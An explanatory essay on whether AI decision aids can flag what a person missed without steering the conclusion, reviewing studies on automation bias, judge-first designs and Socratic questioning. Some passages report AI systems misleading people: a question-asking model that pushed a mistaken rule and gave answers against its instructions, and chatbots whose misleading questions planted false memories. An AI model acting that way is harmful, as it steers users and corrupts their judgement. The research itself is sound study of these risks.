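# Can an AI point out what a human missed without steering the conclusion?

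## What counts as steering, and why does independent judgement matter?

AI decision support is software that helps a person, such as a doctor, teacher or manager, make a decision for which that person stays responsible. Most of it supplies an answer, such as a diagnosis, a risk score or a suggested action. Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, call "decision support" a misnomer because the tools give doctors ready-made conclusions that compete with the doctors' own judgement. In a different design, the AI withholds the answer and instead points out what the person has missed, asks questions or criticises a draft, and the person draws the conclusion. This is meant to catch human errors without leading people to copy the AI's judgement. Whether it succeeds depends on what counts as steering, and it is only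 worth the effort if independent judgement is valuable.

### Four kinds of help with one draft plan

A junior doctor in an emergency department sees a man with chest pain. His heart tracing looks normal, and so does his blood test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. The doctor diagnoses a strained muscle and writes a plan to send him home with painkillers. The plan doesn't mention a second blood test, which ought to follow because the nurse took the blood one hour after the pain began and troponin can take several hours to rise.

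The plan is a draft judgement, meaning the decision a person records before seeing any AI output. An AI with access to the notes could respond to it in at least four ways.

| Form of help | What the doctor reads |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | Do not discharge. Treat as a possible heart attack. |
| Omission flag | The plan has one troponin result, from one hour after onset, and no repeat. |
| Question | How long after the pain began did the nurse take the blood? |
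| Critique | The plan rules out a heart attack on one troponin sample, taken too early to do so. |

A recommendation states which answer or action the person should choose. An omission flag names something the person did not consider or record, without stating a conclusion. In question-only assistance, the AI only asks questions and withholds its own answer. A critique identifies a flaw in a piece of work, whether a person's or an AI's.

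The boundaries between a flag, a critique and a recommendation are not sharp. Anyone who reads the critique can guess what the AI would have recommended. The flag also reveals a lot, because the AI chose to mention troponin when the plan also omits the man's family history, a chest X-ray and any question about recent long flights. Leakage is the extent to which a reader can guess the withheld conclusion from the flags or questions.

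The weaker forms of help might be enough because, according to Sokol and colleagues, most diagnostic errors come from putting information together badly under time pressure and uncertainty, rather than from missing medical knowledge. The junior doctor already knows that early troponin results can mislead, and only needs to think of it. Medicine already has techniques for this, called cognitive forcing, which prompt people to account for overlooked or disconfirming evidence, and an omission flag automates one of them.

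### Relying too much, too little, or on silence

Over-reliance is accepting AI output that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting AI output that is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that tried to measure the two. Both ideas fit recommendations well but flags awkwardly. The flag about the missing troponin is true whether or not the man is having a heart attack, so a doctor can accept it and still make the wrong decision.

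Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to assume nothing is wrong when it gives no alert, instead of checking for oneself. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, where the person follows incorrect advice, and errors of omission, where the person fails to act because no prompt came. In the chest-pain case, a doctor makes an error of commission by admitting a healthy man because of a bad recommendation, and an error of omission by sending a sick man home because the screen showed no flags.

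Errors of omission deserve more attention in a tool that only flags gaps, because such a tool will often flag nothing. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a 2017 experiment, tested this with software that warns of prescribing mistakes. Correct alerts cut errors by 58.8%. But when the software failed to raise a needed alert, participants missed 28.7% more errors than a control group working without the software. Many of the missed errors were serious, and some were potentially lethal. An explicit all-clear may be even worse. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* notes that automation bias is reportedly strongest when the machine's advice is that a case is normal.

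Anchoring is giving too much weight to the first answer or figure one sees. Sokol and colleagues describe the clinical version as sticking to an initial impression despite later evidence against it, and they pair it with premature closure, which is settling on a conclusion before considering all the evidence. The anchor can be the AI's answer, if the doctor sees that first, or the doctor's own draft. Asking for a draft before showing any AI output removes the risk of anchoring on the AI's answer, but it may well increase the risk of anchoring on the draft.

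### Changed, right, and one's own

Suppose the doctor reads the flag, orders a second troponin test and keeps the man in hospital. Three questions are easy to confuse here: whether the doctor changed their mind, whether the change was right, and whether it came from the doctor's own weighing of the evidence.

Researchers have good tools for measuring how far an AI's advice moves people, regardless of who was right. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces these tools to the judge-advisor framework, an older experimental set-up in which a "judge" receives advice from an "advisor" and decides what to do with it. The switch fraction is how often people drop their first answer for the AI's. For numerical estimates, the weight of advice is the distance the person moved divided by the distance between their first estimate and the advice. A doctor who puts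 the risk of a heart attack at 10%, sees an AI estimate of 50% and settles on 20% has moved 10 points out of a possible 40, a weight of 0.25.

Experimenters also need the true answer to judge whether a change was right. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes a common scheme for cases where either the person or the AI starts out right and the other starts out wrong. If the person's initial answer is right and the advice is wrong, keeping the answer is correct self-reliance and switching is over-reliance. If the initial answer is wrong and the advice is right, switching is correct AI reliance and keeping the answer is incorrect self-reliance. The scheme can't be used to infer reliance when the person and the AI agreed from the start.

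The third matter, whose reasoning produced the change, is independent of the other two. A doctor might order the second troponin only because a red box blocks the discharge button until someone deals with it. That change is right, but the doctor made it without weighing anything. Another doctor might read the flag, think hard about it, overestimate the danger and admit a man with a strained muscle. That change is wrong, but it came entirely from the doctor's own reasoning. A third might have doubts about the plan, see an empty list of flags and stop checking, in which case the tool determined the outcome even though the plan didn't change.

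Steering means moving a person towards a particular conclusion by some means other than their own weighing of the evidence. The red box and the empty list both steer, but the flag that the second doctor misjudged does not, because the doctor thought about it.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, uses the word more narrowly. It forbids the assistant to steer a user "in pursuit of an agenda of its own", and lists psychological manipulation, concealment of relevant facts and selective emphasis as possible means. The red box steers without having an agenda, so the broader definition is more useful for judging tools. Concealment is also a problem for an AI that only asks questions. If it estimates that the man is probably having a heart attack but only asks about the timing of a blood sample, it is concealing the most relevant information it has. OpenAI's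 honesty rules also tell the assistant not to withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding, unless someone with the authority to do so has explicitly instructed otherwise. A doctor who chooses a questions-only tool has given that instruction only if they knew the AI could have an answer it wasn't sharing.

Philosophers have run into similar difficulties in defining manipulation. A popular idea is that manipulation bypasses a person's rational deliberation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) objects that this definition is too narrow, because few everyday tactics bypass deliberation completely. A refinement defines manipulation as hidden influence. This fits framing effects, as when a surgeon quotes a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% fatality rate, which seems to make patients likelier to agree to the operation, but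 it doesn't fit nagging and guilt trips, which are hard to miss. Steering covers both the surgeon's choice of figure and an alert that keeps coming back until the doctor gives in. Calling something steering doesn't imply that it is wrong, since the surgeon has to give one of the two figures first and may not be trying to influence the patient. Still, the fact that some influence is unavoidable is a poor excuse for exploiting it. The encyclopedia compares this to a packed subway car, where passengers can't avoid bumping into one another, and one of them takes advantage of the crowding to push a rival for a job out of the door.

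### What accuracy hides

Suppose doctors draft 100 judgements, each a choice between two answers, and get 70 right. They then see omission flags and may revise. They correct 12 of the 30 wrong drafts and change 5 of the 70 right ones to the wrong answer. Accuracy rises from 70% to 77% (70 + 12 − 5 = 77).

The helpful switch rate is the share of wrong drafts that become right after AI help, here 12 out of 30, or 40%. The harmful switch rate is the share of right drafts that become wrong, here 5 out of 70, or about 7%. Very different tools can produce the same 77%:

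| Tool | Wrong drafts corrected | Right drafts spoiled | Helpful switch rate | Harmful switch rate | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 of 30 | 0 of 70 | 23% | 0% | 77% |
| B (the example) | 12 of 30 | 5 of 70 | 40% | 7% | 77% |
| C | 30 of 30 | 23 of 70 | 100% | 33% | 77% |

Tool A never leads a doctor to abandon a correct decision. Tool C corrects every wrong decision but also overturns a third of the correct ones. Which is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which accuracy doesn't measure. Yet studies usually report accuracy, as did 16 of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. They point out that neither accuracy nor the switch fraction shows whether people relied on the AI appropriately. Most of the studies could report more, because 20 of them had people record a decision before seeing the AI's advice, which is needed to calculate both switch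 rates.

The two rates also show who should use a tool. If *a* is the share of right drafts, *h* the helpful switch rate and *s* the harmful one, final accuracy is *a* + *h*(1 − *a*) − *sa*. With tool B's rates, the gains and losses cancel when *a* is about 85%. If doctors whose drafts are right 95% of the time use tool B, it corrects 2 errors per hundred cases but creates nearly 7, so accuracy drops to about 90%. This assumes the same rates apply to them, which would need measuring, since better doctors might also be better at ignoring bad prompts. Some of the 12 corrections may also have happened without the flags, because people catch mistakes just by looking again. Measuring how many requires a comparison group that revises without AI help.

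Even so, the switch rates measure whether changes were right, not whether the AI steered the doctors. Suppose the doctors work out the AI's withheld answer from its flags and adopt it, and the AI is right 95% of the time whatever the draft was. The helpful switch rate is then 95% and the harmful one 5%. Both are better than tool B's rates, even though the doctors didn't use their own judgement.

### What independence is worth

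If obedience can score that well, independent judgement needs a justification, and the oldest one is arithmetical. If three judges each reach the right verdict 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, all three are right 51.2% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) and exactly two are right 38.4% of the time (3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2). A majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time, so the panel makes about half as many mistakes as a single judge. If the three always make the same errors, the majority is right 80% of the time, no more often than one judge alone.

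This is a small instance of a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If voters are independent and each is more likely right than wrong, their majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns that judges who never speak to one another can still have correlated errors, because they share evidence, concepts and working conditions. An AI that sends the same flags to all three judges is another shared cause of correlated errors.

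So an AI can make each judge more accurate while making the panel less accurate. If the AI is right 88% of the time and all three judges follow it, each judge's accuracy rises from 80% to 88%, but the panel's falls from 89.6% to 88%.

The argument for independence is weaker when the AI is strong. If the AI is right 95% of the time, three judges who defer to it do better than three who judge independently. But independent judges can still catch some of the AI's mistakes. Suppose the AI misses 5% of heart attacks and a doctor working alone misses 20%. If their misses are unrelated and either one can raise the alarm, only 1% of heart attacks get past both, though there are more false alarms. If the doctor relaxes whenever the AI raises no alarm, 5% are missed again. The real figure for independent checks would be higher than 1%, because heart attacks with unusual symptoms are hard for both to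 spot, but a doctor who sometimes catches what the AI misses still does better than one who never looks.

This arithmetic doesn't apply to decisions that have no correct answer for a majority to find, and people take those to AI too. In one example from OpenAI's document, a user wonders whether to break up with a partner. The approved reply asks when things started to change, and the rejected one is a plain yes. OpenAI approves the question because it supports the user's autonomy in making big life decisions, a reason that holds however good the advice would have been. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, makes the same point about careers and other life choices. A person can have plenty of options and feel no coercion when an AI has already framed one path as the realistic or responsible one, so the choice still looks like the person's own. Ji separates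 how someone comes to enter a future from how that future turns out, since a person may drift into a satisfying life or truly choose a painful one.

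## How strongly do AI recommendations pull people, and does judging first help?

The value of omission flags and questions depends on how well people do when the AI simply gives its answer, which researchers have studied at length. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the set-ups, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. People with AI help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

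When the AI was stronger than the people, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54 standard deviations, but when the people were stronger, the combination beat both by 0.46. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%, so they would have done better by copying it. When the task was to classify pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at noticing when the AI is wrong. Adding an explanation or a confidence score to the AI's answer made no significant difference on average.

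Most of these experiments predate the wide use of language models, but doctors using a language model have also scored well below the model alone. In a randomised trial described in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, doctors without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

### Doctors who could check the sources

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tracked doctors' changes of mind on each decision. They built a system called CORA, which searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, then has a language model choose an answer and list the passages it used. The model was Llama-4 Scout, which a hospital can run on its own computers. Forty-six doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions from a pool of 320, for a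 total of 736 decisions.

For each question, the doctor first chose an answer alone. The screen then showed CORA's answer with the cited passages, and the doctor marked whether each passage supported that answer. The researchers asked doctors to rate the passages regardless of whether CORA's answer seemed correct. Finally, the doctor kept or changed the original answer. The researchers hid the titles of the sources so that a textbook's reputation wouldn't influence the ratings, and highlighted relevant sentences so that doctors wouldn't overlook them. They did not warn the doctors that CORA was wrong on some questions, and they gave no feedback.

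Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 of their 215 wrong drafts (a helpful switch rate of 51%) and changed 23 of their 521 correct ones to wrong answers (a harmful switch rate of 4%). CORA had the right answer in all 110 corrected cases. In the 44 cases where the doctor and CORA both started out wrong, no doctor ended up right. This suggests that reconsidering did little by itself, although those questions were probably harder, and the study had no group that reconsidered without CORA's help. The same counts imply that CORA was right in 87.5% of the decisions, so here too the doctors would have scored higher by copying its answers.

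A harmful switch rate of 4% sounds reassuring, but it is low mainly because CORA seldom contradicted a doctor who was right. That happened 48 times, and the doctor gave up the right answer in 17 of them, or 35%. (The other 6 spoiled answers were ones that CORA had also chosen.) How the doctors behaved in a disagreement varied greatly with what they thought of the citations:

| Situation | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to |
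|---|---|---|
| CORA right, doctor wrong: doctor adopts CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA wrong, doctor right: doctor keeps own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Resistance to wrong advice was 92% without a convincing citation and 35% with one, but this doesn't establish that the citation caused the difference. The number of cases was small, and the researchers didn't assign good and bad citations at random. The doctors also rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so a doctor who was already starting to agree with it may have rated its sources more favorably. Chanda and colleagues call the finding observational and want experiments that vary the quality of the citations and the correctness of the answer separately. Even so, in 15 of 23 cases, a doctor who had committed to the right answer switched to a wrong one after reading the sources for the wrong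 answer. Chanda and colleagues point out that a passage can be about the right disease or drug without containing the fact needed to answer the question.

### When the advice is wrong

An earlier experiment on mammograms found a much larger effect. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, the standard rating of how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

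| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

These percentages compare mammograms that had right suggestions with mammograms that had wrong ones, not reading with AI and reading without it. It is also unusual for a system to make no errors in 10 cases and then be wrong in 30% of the cases that follow. Sánchez concludes more generally that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, and doesn't establish how large or lasting the harm is.

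In other experiments, wrong advice also misled inexperienced readers, but the results for experts were mixed. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in the arteries of the brain, with and without AI marks. When the AI marked aneurysms that weren't there, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. For very experienced readers, it stayed at 63%. Each of those percentages is based on only 30 readings. AI can also mislead readers by failing to mark a cancer. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a study in which this error cut readers' median sensitivity on mammograms from 71% to 39%.

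When people estimate a quantity, researchers can measure how far advice moves them as well as whether they switch. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. Half the images in each round had a time limit. AI help improved the estimates overall, but the experts replaced a correct estimate of their own with a wrong one after bad advice at a rate of about 7%. Earlier studies in other branches of medicine found rates between 6% and 11%. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

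Rosbach and colleagues then modelled each final estimate as a weighted average of the expert's own first estimate and the AI's. The two had nearly equal weight, and the AI's share grew under time pressure. They interpret this as anchoring, but the evidence for that is weak, because someone with two independent and equally good estimates ought to go about halfway between them. People usually move too little, only about 30% of the way towards advice. Giving the AI more weight under time pressure may also have been sensible, since the pressure made the experts' own estimates worse. The reversals are better evidence of harm, because in those cases the expert had been right at first.

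### The option of not knowing

Outside an experiment, people can often put off a decision. A doctor, for example, can order a second blood test before choosing between admission and discharge. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested how AI advice affects people's willingness to hold off. In five experiments with 3,132 people, they asked participants six questions about details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details they expected online text to leave out, and they chose a language model that answered nearly all the questions incorrectly.

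In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. A replication found 44% and 3%. In the last experiment, the advice appeared without anyone asking for it, and the share declined dropped from 35% to 1%. Across the three experiments that scored answers, people with no money at stake were right 27.5% of the time without the AI and 9.2% with it. In the one experiment that measured confidence, the average rose from 30 without the AI to 76 with it, on a scale of 100.

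Small payments helped a little. When participants gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten for a wrong one and saw a reminder before every question, those with the AI declined to answer 8% of the questions, up from 2% but still far below the 41% declined by those without it. The payments also led people to consult the AI less often and answer more questions correctly when they had access to it.

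Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the AI was nearly always wrong, participants can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool. But participants had little way of knowing it was unreliable, and it is reasonable to replace "I don't know" with an answer from something that is usually right. The drop in right answers is harder to justify. If people had only replaced "I don't know" with the AI's mistakes, the number of right answers would have stayed the same, so some people must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right. Nobody yet knows whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually correct.

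### Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's

The simplest remedy is to ask people for a draft judgement before they see the AI's answer. This is a cognitive forcing function, an interface feature that interrupts quick acceptance of the answer. Other such features show the answer only on request or make the user wait for it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested these features in 2021 by asking people to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. People who answered before seeing a wrong suggestion did better, and followed it less, than people who saw it first. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, who summarise the study in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), report that wrong suggestions still influenced every group to some extent.

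Order matters in shopping too. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) had 278 people rate four Amazon products after reading an AI summary of the customer reviews and the reviews themselves, in either order. The summary changed opinions more when people read it first, while the reviews had about the same effect whether they came first or second. Participants rated the reviews as more helpful and often underestimated how much the summaries had influenced them.

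Agudo and colleagues tested whether judging first still helps once people see the AI's answer. In their first experiment, 150 people read witness testimony in three criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A supposed AI assessed the first two cases correctly and the last one incorrectly. One group judged each case and then saw the AI's assessment, which they could confirm or modify. The other group saw the AI's assessment before judging.

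In the case where the AI was wrong, 66.2% of the people who judged before seeing its assessment were right, compared with 36.8% of those who saw the assessment first. After the judge-first group saw the wrong assessment, only 43.2% of them were right. In the AI-first group, 34.2% were right after confirming or modifying the assessment, and the difference between the two groups' final results was small enough to be chance. A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, had the same outcome. In that experiment, 31.3% of the judge-first group and 29.5% of the AI-first group were right in all three cases where the AI was wrong.

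Few people adopted the AI's verdict. In the first experiment, 10 of the 74 people in the judge-first group ended up agreeing with the wrong AI, 32 were right, and 32 settled on "medium". The bad advice seems to have left people unsure more often than it persuaded them. The interface may have contributed, because the last step asked them to confirm or modify the AI's assessment rather than their own first judgment. Agudo and colleagues copied this format from RisCanvi, a system that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending in Catalonia, where officials reportedly disagree with the rating 3.2% of the time.

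In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's findings from the start, while others recorded provisional findings first and could then revise them. This second group agreed less with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They rarely changed a provisional finding when the AI disagreed, so they seem to have anchored on their own judgments. They also rated the AI as less useful and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they and the AI disagreed.

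Radiologists who judged first lost some accuracy by sticking to their own judgments, because the AI was more accurate than they were. The loss was small, since those who saw the AI's findings first copied its mistakes as well as its correct findings and were only marginally more accurate. Judging first didn't take longer, which surprised Fogliato and colleagues because other cognitive forcing functions had reduced reliance on AI but slowed decisions. They cite two earlier studies with laypeople, one of which found that judging first marginally improved accuracy, while the other found no difference.

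### Who settles the disagreement?

A draft made in advance is free of the AI's influence, but it doesn't help the person decide what to do when the AI disagrees. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) examined a method that takes this decision out of the person's hands. A person and an AI judge the case separately, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. Berger and colleagues simulated this using more than 41,000 human decisions from ten existing datasets, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfake videos. In all ten datasets, the method was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

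In six of the ten datasets, the people who received advice had already judged the same cases without it. The method that did worse therefore also included judging first in those datasets, so this result does not prove that judging first beats seeing advice first. The methods differed in who settled disagreements between the person and the AI. On average, the AI was right and the person wrong in 21 of every 100 cases, and the person was right and the AI wrong in 13.

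| Who settles it | Right when the AI was right (21 cases) | Right when the AI was wrong (13 cases) | Total right out of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same person, after seeing the advice | 34% | 80% | about 17.5 |
| A second person, without the advice | 71% | 47% | about 21 |

People who had seen the advice mostly stuck to their first answer. This helped when the AI was wrong, but the AI was right more often, so sticking to their answers hurt more than it helped. Following the AI in every disagreement would also have produced 21 right answers.

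Berger and colleagues use a standard measure from signal detection theory to separate two possible faults, taking too little advice and being unable to tell good advice from bad. Let *H* be the share of right advice that people accept, and *F* the share of wrong advice. Their ability to tell the two apart is measured by *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. A *d′* of zero means people accept wrong advice as readily as right advice.

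For the people who had seen the advice, *H* is 0.34 and *F* is 0.20, so *d′* is about 0.43. The tie-breakers never saw any advice, but we can score them the same way if we count agreement with the AI as acceptance. Their *H* is 0.71 and *F* is 0.53, so *d′* is about 0.48. On these averages, the tie-breakers were barely better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. They did better mainly because, with no earlier answer of their own to defend, they sided more often with an AI that was mostly correct.

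The tie-break method therefore depends on an accurate AI. Across the ten datasets, the AI was right 77% of the time. When it was wrong, the method was about 12 points less accurate than people with advice. The method also needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task.

Telling good advice from bad is hard because it takes much the same knowledge as getting the answer right. A doctor who doesn't know that troponin rises slowly will misjudge the man with chest pain and will see nothing wrong when an AI recommends sending him home. If the AI gives only a bare recommendation, the doctor learns nothing new about the patient, only that the AI's answer differs from their own, and Fogliato and colleagues note that people find it hard to reverse a decision they have already made.

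General warnings don't seem to solve the problem either. Sánchez cites a trial in which wrong advice from a language model still misled doctors who had training in how such systems fail. An omission flag or a critique of the person's reasoning avoids part of the problem because it points to something in the case that the person can check. The doctor can look up when the nurse took the blood without first deciding whether to trust the AI.

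## Do questions leave people freer than answers?

A question tells the doctor less than an omission flag does. In the chest-pain case, a doctor who is asked only when the nurse took the blood has to look up the time and work out why it matters. The hope behind asking only questions is that people who do this work will reach their own conclusions. Some experiments support that hope, but others found that questions can create false beliefs or make people check less carefully.

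### Better answers after questions

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, tested whether people spot bad arguments more easily when an AI turns its explanation into a question. They had 204 people judge whether short arguments on divisive subjects were logically valid. Some got no feedback, some got an AI's verdict with an explanation, and some got a question instead. In one argument, the evidence that governments can't achieve equality of opportunity was the repeal of a 2010 equality bill in Britain. The AI's question, reproduced on Microsoft's design guidance page *AI-framed questioning*, was whether the failure of one bill means that no other government action could succeed.

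Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Questions for Critical Reflection in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making*, use a medical example to show how an explanation can be turned into a question. The explanation "The patient has the flu because of a headache" becomes the question of whether, if the patient has a headache, it follows that they have the flu. Both mention the headache, the flu and the supposed link between them, but the question leaves the reader to judge the link.

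People who got questions recognised flawed arguments more often than people who got no feedback or people who got the verdict and explanation. This is surprising because the AI was always correct, so people with the explanation could have scored perfectly by agreeing with it. Business Digest's *Don’t believe everything AI tells you* reports that half of the participants accepted an argument that violent video games cause aggression because one player stabbed another after losing at Counter-Strike, so the task wasn't trivial. MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking* reports that the questions also made people want more information before deciding.

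The improvement was on flawed arguments, though, and "does it follow?" rather invites the answer no. Someone who always answered no would catch every flawed argument and reject every sound one, so we can't tell from a gain on flawed arguments alone whether participants reasoned better or were just more suspicious. The AI also chose which link to question, and it was always correct, so participants never faced a question that drew their attention to the wrong place.

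Khadar, Runningen and colleagues (2025), in *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd*, studied longer exchanges. Each of 133 people labelled two short texts, discussed each label with a language model, and then kept or changed it. One task was to decide whether a product review was sarcastic. The other was to decide whether a sentence expressed a certain relation, for example whether a sentence about a man dying "in his home in London" expresses that he lived there. The researchers instructed the model, Claude 3 Haiku, to question people's reasoning in the manner of Socrates, to be humble and respectful, and to use no outside knowledge.

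People changed 24% of their labels on the relation task and 6% on the sarcasm task. On the 21 relation sentences with a known correct answer, accuracy rose from 53.5% to 64.8%. In an earlier study, where people discussed the same kinds of labels with one another, accuracy rose only from 47.2% to 48.9%. But Khadar and colleagues did not randomly assign people to the model or to human partners, and they had no comparison group that reviewed its labels alone.

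Their percentages correspond to these counts:

| Correct answer | Right before the dialogue | Right after it |
|---|---|---|
| The sentence expresses the relation | 18 of 26 | 17 of 26 |
| The sentence does not express it | 20 of 45 | 29 of 45 |

The entire gain came from people moving towards "not expressed", and one of the model's mistakes pushed them in the same direction. In some conversations it wrongly insisted that a sentence had to state the relation outright rather than imply it, which led some people to change their labels. One participant thanked it for clearing this up. In another conversation, it stopped asking questions and told the participant that "not expressed" was the more accurate label.

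Still, a greater readiness to say "not expressed" doesn't fully explain the change, because that alone would have led to many more wrong answers in the top row. People's *d′*, which measures how well they tell two kinds of case apart, rose from about 0.36 to about 0.77. With only 71 labels, the improvement could be partly luck, but it fits Khadar and colleagues' observation that the model corrected misunderstandings of the task more often than it caused them.

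### Where the questions come from

Danry's AI questioned a link in an argument that was already written out, whereas a system in a clinic has to find something worth asking about in a patient's record. Researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands have worked on this problem since at least 2022. Their "reflection machines" question people who are using a decision-support tool to make a decision.

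Their 2025 taxonomy combines a classroom scheme for Socratic questions with a bank of more than 50 questions that people commonly have about AI systems. Two of the taxonomy's ten question types concern the case: whether the information is complete and reliable, and which facts are relevant. Three concern the AI: what data it learned from, whether its recommendation follows from the facts, and where its thresholds lie. The other five concern the decision: the doctor's assumptions, the alternatives, the patient's preferences, the consequences, and anything the doctor could change beforehand to make a treatment more likely to work.

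To fill in the details, Fischer and colleagues use explanation software, which normally estimates which facts about a patient raised or lowered a prediction so that a doctor can see why the system made it. The reflection machine instead turns the same output into a question. If age contributed most to the prediction, the question can be whether age is really relevant for this patient.

A prototype that the group describes in Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Reflection and Forward-Looking Reasoning With Data-Driven Questions*, applies this to chronic low back pain. It copies a tool that clinicians already use, which predicts how likely each of three treatments is to work. Below the predictions, the prototype displays one of five questions, four of which come with information:

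| Question, in short | Information that comes with it |
|---|---|
| Is the patient's age of 47 relevant? | The warning threshold is 50, and age correlates with the effect of surgery. |
| When was the earlier operation, and where on the spine? | Previous surgery reduces the effect of surgery by 15% to 25%. |
| How confident are you? | The tool rates surgery as the most effective option, at 59.92%, with a confidence of 42.58%. |
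| Does the prediction change your first judgement, and why? | None |
| Could the patient's expectation of recovery change from "no" to "yes"? | The predicted effectiveness of surgery would rise from 23.40% to 46.32%. |

The last question takes the most computation. The clinician picks a treatment and chooses whether to look for ways to raise or lower its predicted effectiveness. The system then calculates a prediction for every combination of patient characteristics and picks the one that changes the prediction most while changing the characteristics least. This gives the clinician some control over what the system asks. But the prototype does more than ask questions, since it keeps the predictions on the screen throughout and one of its questions repeats the tool's preferred treatment.

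Six spine specialists who saw the prototype mostly thought the questions wouldn't help them reflect. They already considered previous operations routinely, and they thought the patient's age was less important. They could imagine the questions being useful as reminders at the end of a long day, or for novices who might otherwise rely on the prediction. For instance, a question about the date of an earlier operation might stop a novice from giving weight to surgery from 20 years ago.

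The specialists wanted questions about things outside their standard reasoning. Such questions are hard to generate from the patient's data alone, because the data don't show what the clinician has already considered. The question about the blood sample in the chest-pain case is useful only because the doctor hasn't thought about the timing. AI-Assisted Critical Thinking, another system that uses questions, starts from the person's reasoning instead.

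The Radboud group is also trying a language model in place of the fixed questions. The group gives the model the prediction and a list of the facts for and against it, and instructs it to write a question. Some of the model's questions mentioned variables that were not in the patient data, such as hemoglobin levels. By March 2026, the group had gathered opinions from clinicians and education researchers but had not reported testing whether the questions lead to better decisions.

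### What a question takes for granted

One of the language model's questions was why the clinician would prioritise conservative care (treatment without surgery) despite concerns about the patient's expected recovery, earlier surgery and neuromuscular conditions. This question assumes that the clinician is inclined towards conservative care and that all three concerns are real. Linguists call these assumptions presuppositions. A clinician who answers the question directly accepts them, so one who disagrees has to challenge the question first. The model's instructions were to ask why someone would choose an option despite the reasons against it, so its question is close to an argument against conservative care.

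Psychologists have known for decades that the wording of a question can alter what people remember. In a classic experiment by Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer, people who watched a film of a car accident gave different estimates of the speed depending on the verb in the question, such as "hit" or "bumped". *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports a test with chatbots by a team that included Loftus.

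Researchers showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery. One group then went straight to a memory test. The others first answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which were misleading. One misleading question was whether there was a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had come on foot. Since the question seems to be about a camera, a person can think carefully about the answer and still come to believe there was a car.

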